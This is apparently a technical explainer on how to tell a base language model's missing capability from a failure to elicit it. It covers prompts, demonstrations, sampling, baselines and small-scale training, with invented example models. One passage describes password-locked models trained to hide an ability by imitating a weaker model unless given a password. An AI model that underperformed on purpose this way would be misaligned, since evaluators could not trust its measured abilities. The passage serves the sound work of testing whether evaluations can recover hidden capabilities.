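| Either P or Q. Q. Therefore, | P | no |

Chan and colleagues used greedy decoding and 7,600 prompts for each of the two "if" patterns. Most of the 13 base models (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) gave the predicted continuation to both. The clearest exception was the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, which usually gave it for the valid pattern but much less often for the invalid one. Chan and colleagues read the outputs of the exceptions and found no sign that the models had recognized the fallacy. The outputs mixed up tenses or combined parts of the two clauses, as in "Ann had dinner".

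This is good evidence that a correct conclusion on such prompts doesn't establish logical reasoning. It is weaker evidence for the two circuits, because Chan and colleagues examined only what the models wrote, not which parts of the networks produced it. People also commit this fallacy, so a model could have learned it from human arguments. In addition, the invalid prompt ends with "Therefore," even though nothing new follows from its premises. Writers very rarely stop there, so a model that could tell valid from invalid arguments might still write P.

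### What correct demonstrations change

The obvious remedy is to show the model correct answers first. If every answer so far has been right, another right answer should be the plausible continuation. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to the document being an ordinary quiz, where 98% of printed answers are correct, and 10% to its being a page of common mistakes, where only 10% of answers are correct. Each correct demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of the quiz by 9.8, so two raise its probability to about 99.9%.

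This works only if the model can distinguish correct demonstrated answers from incorrect ones. A model that can't identify which animals lay eggs will assign "C" the same probability in both kinds of document, so the odds won't change. This does little harm in practice, because a model that can't judge the demonstrations probably can't answer the test question either. Its low score would then be accurate, unless the demonstrations were much harder than the test.

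Chan and colleagues concede in a footnote that correct examples could in theory control for the problem, but they doubt this works in practice, because a model may copy only the format or the proportions of the labels. The random-label experiments partly support this doubt. But large models often followed consistently reversed labels, so they were sensitive to more than the format.

A harder problem is that correct demonstrations can fit more than one rule. A prompt full of valid "If P, then Q. P. Therefore, Q" examples fits both logic and the copying rule. Only an example where the two disagree, such as "If P, then Q. Q. Therefore, nothing follows", would favor logic. The objection is therefore still strong for tests built from a few sentence templates. It is much weaker for a varied exam, because no simple copying rule would keep picking the right option across hundreds of questions.

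Chan and colleagues regard prompting and steering methods that get a base model to follow instructions as possible controls, but they say the researcher must show that the control worked. They recommend testing instruction-tuned models instead, though they acknowledge that tuning doesn't guarantee that a model will follow instructions either. For example, the instruction-tuned Mistral that Long and colleagues tested seldom gave a valid answer on TREC without demonstrations.

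### Do base and tuned models succeed on the same tasks?

The last step of the argument, that findings need not carry over, is partly an empirical matter. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, had published relevant results in January of that year. They instruction-tuned 90 models in all, so that they could control the training data. For the main comparison, they tuned Llama-2 13B three times on 20,000 examples drawn from 37 tasks, then compared the tuned versions without demonstrations to the base model with them. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 21 test tasks, averaged over the three runs:

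| Task | Chance | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | Tuned, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| Causal judgment | 50 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
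| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 33 | 32.1 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| SNLI (the same, for picture captions) | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |

On the top four tasks, the base model with demonstrations and the tuned model succeed and fail together. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation across tasks and conclude that instruction tuning adds no fundamentally new capabilities. They measured it with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares each task's rank in one model's results with its rank in the other's. If d is the difference between the two ranks and n the number of tasks,

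> ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The published averages for the base model with demonstrations and for the tuned model have a rank correlation (ρ) of about 0.68 across the 21 tasks. These scores mix accuracy with measures of text overlap, and chance accuracy differs from task to task. But ranking only the 14 tasks with ordinary accuracy scores, by points above chance, gives nearly the same correlation, 0.70.

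The correlation is real, but it is poor evidence that a tuned model inherits its limits from its own base model, because some tasks are easier than others for any language model. When we compare the tuned Llama with Mistral 7B, a different company's base model, given demonstrations, ρ is still about 0.65.

The bottom three rows are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. The tuned model may have learned SNLI and MNLI during tuning, which included both tasks, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Bigoulaeva and colleagues left every task of this family out of the tuning, the tuned model still scored 66.3% on QNLI and 51.2% on MNLI, against 51.5% and 41.5% for the base model with demonstrations. Either other tasks in the mixture taught it something useful, or the demonstrations failed to bring out an ability that the base model already had.

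Tuning can hide an ability as well. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that their tuned Mistral models tended to add extra text, and sometimes printed every option with a check mark emoji beside the chosen one, which interfered with the scoring. That may be why one of them scored 1.9% on GSM8K, while the base model scored 62.3% with demonstrations.

The prompt strongly affected both kinds of model. When Bigoulaeva and colleagues translated the SocialIQA prompt into Scottish Gaelic, the base Llama's score with demonstrations fell from 63.7% to 34.4% and the tuned one's from 61.1% to 33.6%, about what guessing would give. An evaluator who had only the Gaelic prompt would have concluded that neither model could do the task.

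For Llama-2 13B, success in the base model predicted the tuned model's performance more reliably than failure did. On the multiple-choice tasks where demonstrations took the base model well above chance, the tuned model also did well. Where the base model stayed near chance even with demonstrations, the tuned model sometimes failed too and sometimes scored 80%. Chan and colleagues' warning against generalizing from base models therefore applies mainly to tasks that base models fail.

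## Tests that separate a failure of elicitation from a missing capability

A base model that gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right isn't just guessing, since guessing would give about 250, with a standard deviation of about 14. Unless the prompt gave away the answers or the model had memorized the test, the model has the ability, even if it later fails with another prompt. If the model gets only 250 right, the evaluator learns much less, because another prompt or scoring method might work. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, even after excluding prompts that supply the capability themselves.

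Failed tests are still evidence that a model lacks an ability, and that evidence is stronger when the tests usually reveal the ability in models that have it. Suppose an evaluator thinks it 50% likely that a model has an ability, and the tests would reveal it 90% of the time if so. If the tests fail, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%. A weaker test, such as a single prompt, might reveal the ability only 30% of the time, in which case a failure would lower the probability only to about 41%.

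### Eight tests, roughly in order of cost

The order of the tests matters because an early problem can invalidate a later test. For example, comparing random labels with correct ones is pointless if the extractor can't parse the outputs.

1. Read about 50 raw outputs. Blank lines, copied options and exam headers point to an elicitation failure. If the extractor has missed correct answers, fix it before going on. Clear but wrong letters leave both explanations open.
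2. Measure the valid-answer rate and the accuracy among valid answers, whose product is the score. If few outputs are valid, the score is nearly useless as a measure of ability. If almost all are valid and accuracy is near chance, unreadable answers aren't the cause.
3. Add demonstrations that show only the format. If accuracy jumps, the model could already do the task. If the outputs become valid but accuracy stays at chance, something besides the format is wrong.
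4. Switch to demonstrations of the real task, first with random labels and then with correct ones. If random labels help as much as correct ones, the model didn't need the examples to learn the rule. If only correct labels help, the model may have learned the rule from the prompt, or used the labels to choose between rules it already knew.
5. Score both the letters and the answer texts. A high score for texts and a low one for letters suggests that the model knows the answers but can't match them to letters.
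6. Vary the layout, the number of demonstrations, and the order of the examples and options. If some versions score well on fresh questions, the ability is there but hard to bring out. Chance accuracy in every version makes a missing capability more likely.
7. Draw many samples for each question. If the right answer is the most common valid answer, the model has the ability even if greedy decoding rarely produces it.
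8. Train the model on a few hundred examples at most, and test it on different questions. A large gain from very little training suggests that the ability was already there. A slow gain suggests that training taught it.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether the ability exists can stop at the first well-controlled success, but claiming that the ability is missing requires all eight tests.

A format-only demonstration for the plant question must not contain any science. One way to write it is to put the answer in the question:

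```
Question: Which of these words is "spoon"?
 A. fork
 B. plate
 C. spoon
 D. cup
Answer: C
```

A multiple-choice demonstration with no science content shows a model that a letter follows "Answer:" and that the letter belongs to the matching option. It can't teach the model a science fact, such as what plants take in, so any gain in science accuracy must come from something the model had already learned.

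### Three invented models

Suppose an evaluator runs these tests on three base models, called Alder, Birch and Cedar, using 1,000 four-option science questions. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations, valid-answer rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| No demonstrations, accuracy | 28% | 10% | 10% |
| Format-only demonstrations, valid-answer rate | 99% | 99% | 99% |
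| Format-only demonstrations, accuracy | 70% | 25% | 26% |
| Science demonstrations with random labels | 69% | 24% | 25% |
| Science demonstrations with correct labels | 72% | 26% | 27% |
| Option scoring of letters | 71% | 25% | 26% |
| Option scoring of answer texts | 66% | 26% | 68% |
| Option scoring of answer texts, question removed | 30% | 26% | 31% |
| Best of 20 layouts, scored on fresh questions | 73% | 25% | 28% |
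| Most common valid letter in 20 samples | 71% | 25% | 27% |
| Letters after training on 500 other questions | 74% | 27% | 67% |

Alder first scored 28%, about what guessing would produce, because it gave a valid answer to only 40% of the questions. It got 70% of those right. With format-only demonstrations, nearly all its answers were valid and its accuracy rose to 70%. The demonstrations contained no science, so the low first score was a failure of elicitation. Accuracy rose by only a few more points in the remaining tests, and random labels worked almost as well as correct ones.

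Birch's answers became just as readable, but its accuracy stayed at 25%. Its other results are also all within about two standard deviations of chance. The evaluator can say that, relative to the methods in the table, Birch lacks something these questions require. To find out what, the evaluator could test Birch on more questions like the one about the spoon. If Birch gets 95% of those right, it can use the lettered format and probably lacks the science.

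The first four tests don't distinguish Cedar from Birch. But Cedar scores 68% on answer texts, and this falls to 31% when the evaluator removes the question, so it isn't just choosing the most common phrases. Cedar knows much of the science but hasn't learned to link an answer to its letter. Its low letter score is therefore an elicitation failure if the evaluator wants to measure knowledge of science, but a missing capability if the evaluator wants to measure performance on lettered exams. After training, its letter score rises to about its text score, which suggests that it learned to use the letters but learned little new science.

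### Readable answers without better answers

Two studies from 2026 describe models that could have produced results like Birch's, although neither study is about base models. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models on ambiguous phrases. One prompt began "She deposited money at the" and offered the options (A) "bank branch" and (B) "river bank". A hint about a muddy shore then indicated that B was correct. The prompts included 0, 1, 5 or 10 examples that demonstrated only the answer format.

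Qwen-0.5B and LLaMA-3B scored 0.48 however many examples they were given. Option A was correct in 48% of the prompts, so a model that always chose A would get the same score. On the same task, Mistral-7B improved from 0.80 with no examples to 0.91 with ten, and Qwen-14B improved from 0.66 to 0.76.

Demonstrations didn't help the two weaker models, but this doesn't prove that these models can't use the hint, because a strong preference for the letter A would produce the same score. This is a serious possibility for LLaMA-3B, which came within 0.2 points of LLaMA-8B on an instruction-following benchmark. Scoring the words "bank branch" and "river bank" instead of the letters would help to distinguish the two explanations. The gains are also uncertain, because the 100 prompts were only 20 different items, each repeated five times. Mistral's improvement of 11 points therefore amounts to about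 two items.

In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) separated format from ability more cleanly. They tested six models that take audio as well as text on four tasks: transcribing speech, recognizing a speaker's emotion, recognizing a speaker's gender, and answering questions about sounds. Each answer had to follow a rule, such as using only capital letters, or include written reasoning. They scored compliance with the format separately from the answer, so better formatting alone could not raise the task score much.

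When the prompt stated the format rule, one example raised format compliance from 60.1% to 98.6% for Phi-4-Multimodal and from 66.8% to 98.0% for BLSP-Emo. Task scores stayed mostly flat, even with eight examples. Qwen2-Audio never got above about 57% compliance. Examples also worked less well when the researchers removed the written rule. Given several examples, DeSTA2.5-Audio's compliance fell from 98.8% to 69.4% on the three tasks other than questions about sounds. An evaluator who wants readable answers should therefore check that the examples have worked.

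A flat task score may be a sign of a missing capability in a weak model, but not in a strong one. A model that already transcribes speech well, for example, has little room to improve.

Piao and colleagues also ran a version of the random-label test on two of the models, without written instructions. They paired each audio clip with the label of another clip. Compliance didn't change, and neither model got much worse at recognizing emotion, but both got noticeably worse at transcription. The emotion task had only four possible labels, so the labels alone could indicate what the task was. A transcript that doesn't match its clip gives no indication that the task is transcription. The random-label test is therefore much easier to interpret when the task has a short list of allowed answers.

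### Many samples and the success of guessing

The earlier calculation with ten samples of the plant question is a case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If an evaluator draws n samples for a question and c of them are correct, then for any k up to n,

> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct sample. With 20 samples, 3 of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 6,188 / 15,504, or about 60%. The evaluator then averages over the questions.

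If each sample is correct with probability p, the formula estimates 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table compares a model that guesses among four options with two others:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 25% | 68% | 94% | 99.7% |
| Knows half the answers and guesses the rest | 62.5% | 84% | 97% | 99.8% |
| Always repeats the same answer, 60% of them right | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

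With ten samples, pass@k hardly distinguishes a model that knows half the answers from one that knows nothing, and both score far above the model that is right 60% of the time. Subtracting the guessing score doesn't help much, because it leaves almost no difference to measure.

For multiple-choice questions, taking the most common valid answer works better. The imaginary model that answers the plant question with "B" 16% of the time gives the three wrong letters a total probability of 4%. In 100 samples, it would write "B" about 16 times, another letter about 4 times, and boilerplate or other text in the rest, so the most common valid answer would be B. A model that guesses would still score about 25% on average, however many samples the evaluator takes.

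Pass@k is much more useful when a random answer is unlikely to be right. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has only about a 10% chance of finding it in 100 samples. A program that passes a demanding set of tests is even harder to guess. In these cases, a few correct samples are good evidence that the model can sometimes solve the problem, although a user who can't check the answers won't know which samples to trust.

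### The best of many prompts

Trying 20 prompts and reporting the best gives a model 20 chances to be lucky. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing that best score with the expected best of 20 guessers. Let N be the number of questions, t the number of prompts, and F(j) the probability that one guesser gets at most j questions right. An equivalent form of their formula is

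> expected best score = (1 / N) · Σⱼ [1 − F(j)ᵗ], for j from 0 to N − 1

F(j)ᵗ is the probability that all t guessers get at most j right. With four options, this gives:

| Prompts tried | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 30% | 27% |
| 20 | 33% | 28% |
| 200 | 37% | 29% |

A best score of 33% from 20 prompts on 100 questions is what we would expect from guessing. Even 36% is weak evidence that the model is doing more than guessing, because the best of 20 guessers has about a 17% chance of scoring that high, compared with about 1% for a single guesser.

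Yauney and Mimno tested how often random guessing could explain a best score above chance. They ran three base models with about 7 billion parameters and three instruction-tuned ones, all compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 16 multiple-choice tasks. For each combination of model, task and number of demonstrations, they tried up to 200 sets of demonstrations and kept the best score. In 255 of the 288 combinations, that score was above the accuracy expected from one random guesser. In 56 of those 255, or 22%, it was no better than the best score expected from as many random guessers as there were sets of demonstrations.

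The 22% estimate is probably high because the models were compressed and the tasks were difficult. When Yauney and Mimno applied the same correction to published results from other studies, between 3% and 10% of the scores that had been above chance no longer counted as above chance.

The correction can also be too strict, because it treats the prompts as independent guessers. Twenty prompts for one model share many of their errors. If the model answers "A" every time, all twenty produce the same score, so trying them all gives no more chance of a lucky result than trying one. A best score above the corrected baseline is therefore good evidence of some ability, but a score slightly below it doesn't show that the model was guessing.

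A simpler solution is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another. This uses up questions, and Yauney and Mimno suggest using the corrected baseline to help decide whether a prompt is worth testing on the second set. In their experiments, the corrected baseline gave fewer false alarms than ordinary chance accuracy, but its predictions were correct slightly less often overall (79% against 82%).

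In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue that a result isn't really few-shot if the researcher used hundreds of labeled questions to choose the prompt, since those extra questions also count as help. They tested nine models, the largest being GPT-3, on completing facts such as a person's birthplace. They had about 12 wordings of the prompt for each of 41 kinds of fact, and tried to choose the best wording using only the five examples in the prompt. One of their methods, cross-validation, leaves out each example in turn and measures how well the model predicts it from the other four.

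The wordings chosen this way scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best ones chosen with held-out questions. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated few-shot ability. Some of the gap may be luck, since they seem to have picked the best wording using the same questions they scored it on.

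Their argument matters more for predicting what a developer will get than for testing whether an ability exists. A developer who has five examples and no way to compare prompts should expect the lower score. An evaluator testing for the ability can use as many labeled questions as needed to find a good prompt, provided that the final score comes from questions not used in that search.

### Training as a test

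If no prompt works, the evaluator can train the model on a small number of correct answers, although training can also teach the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well training reveals abilities that are already present by making models with known hidden abilities. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to bring out the better performance without the password.

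On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer was only a letter. So if the evaluator of Birch had stopped after training on 20 questions, the failure would have been very weak evidence of a missing capability. The quality of the examples also mattered. Training on a weaker model's answers raised performance above the weaker model's own level, but often left it well below the level with the password, no matter how many answers the researchers used.

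Password-locked models are a useful check on the method, but their abilities were hidden artificially. A password-locked model has already learned to perform the task well when given a particular string, which may make the ability easier to recover than one that an ordinary base model has never been trained to show.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure how much a model learns during training. Before the model trains on each example, the evaluator records how surprising it finds the correct answer. If the model gives the answer a probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of 0.25 costs 2 bits, and one with a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit. Excess description length, or EDL, compares the total cost of the training answers with the cost of the same number of new answers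 after training:

> EDL = Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, model before training on example i) − n · L_test

Here n is the number of training examples, and L_test is the fully trained model's average surprise on new examples, also in bits. The training sum covers only the first pass through the data.

Suppose an evaluator trains models on 100 four-option questions. The table shows three invented cases:

| Cost of each training answer | Total for training answers | Total for 100 new answers | EDL |
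|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits, then 1.5, then 1, then 0.5 for the rest | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| A steady fall from 2 bits to 0.5 | 125 | 50 | 75 |
| 2 bits throughout, because the labels are random | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The models in the top two rows start with the same predictions and end equally good, so accuracy before and after training can't distinguish them. The top row is what we would expect from elicitation, because three bits were enough to produce the whole improvement. In the middle row, the model took in 75 bits, which looks much more like teaching. An EDL of zero can mean that there was nothing to learn, as in the bottom row, or that the model was already performing well, so EDL has to be read together with the improvement.

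Donoway and colleagues also predict how EDL changes with the amount of training data. In elicitation, EDL per example falls as the dataset grows, because later examples add little. The three bits in the top row would be 0.3 bits per example over 10 examples and 0.03 over 100. In teaching, EDL per example may rise at first. If a skill has ten parts and each example shows one of them at random, a model needs about 29 examples on average to see all ten, and it may not do well on new questions until it has seen most of the parts.

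Learning the answer format can disturb this pattern, because a model often learns the format before the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the surprise at the answer itself. For the plant question, this means counting the surprise at "B" but not at the blank line after it.

The paper previews results from experiments on Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models that agree with these predictions. In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught models a skill such as multiplication in another notation. A task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation. This is stronger evidence than comparing different tasks, because the researchers controlled whether the models already had the skill. The paper leaves the data to a companion study, so these results are harder to assess than the definition.

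They also report that training only a small set of added parameters began to do much worse than training the whole model at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter for elicitation, and at more than 1 bit for teaching. They have no theoretical explanation for these thresholds, so evaluators can't assume they apply generally.

One weakness of EDL as a test is that it depends on the training procedure. With a very low learning rate, even a hidden ability emerges slowly, so the losses can look like the middle row of the table. An evaluator should try several learning rates before concluding that training taught the ability.

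A small EDL also doesn't prove that a model already knew the rule, because a simple rule may take very few bits to learn. Choosing one of 1,024 possible rules takes 10 bits, which ten well-chosen true-or-false labels could supply. A short training run could therefore teach a model that poems about the sun count as better. Donoway and colleagues argue that one label can supply many bits about which rule applies, and they write that this information can exceed the label's own entropy. That is possible for a single unlikely label, but on average a label can't supply more information than its entropy, which is at most 2 bits for four options.

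The same arithmetic applies to larger bodies of knowledge. The labels for 20 four-choice questions supply at most about 40 bits on average, while listing the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions would take up to 2,000 bits. If training on 20 labels raises accuracy on 1,000 varied science questions from 25% to 70%, the model must have learned most of the science before that training. If the same gain takes 50,000 labels, the evaluator can't rule out that the training taught the model the science.

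### What to report with a score

Evaluators of a base model should report enough detail for readers to tell which of these explanations remain possible. They should give the exact model version and the full prompt, including the demonstrations, their order and the last character before the answer. They should also state whether the model wrote its answer or they compared the probabilities of answer options, and whether those options were letters or full answer texts. For written answers, they should include the answer extractor, the stopping rule, the length limit and the percentage of outputs with a valid answer.

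The evaluator should also report the number of questions, chance accuracy, the number of prompts tried, and which questions were used to choose among them. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 papers on few-shot prompting from a 2023 conference and found three that reported the best score over several prompts. Only one of the three gave the number of times the researchers had used the evaluation questions. An evaluator who drew several samples should report how many there were and how they were combined, and one who trained the model should report the amount and kind of training. The evaluator should also publish the raw outputs.

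For Birch, a short report might read:

> Given five correct demonstrations, the base model Birch scored 26% on 1,000 four-option science questions, where chance is 25%. It gave a valid answer to 99% of the questions. Scoring the answer texts also gave 26%. We tried 20 layouts on a separate set of questions, and the best layout scored 25% on new questions. Training on 500 other questions raised accuracy to 27%, which is within the range expected from guessing. The prompts, extractor and outputs are public. We found no evidence that Birch can answer these questions, but we did not test longer reasoning or larger amounts of training.
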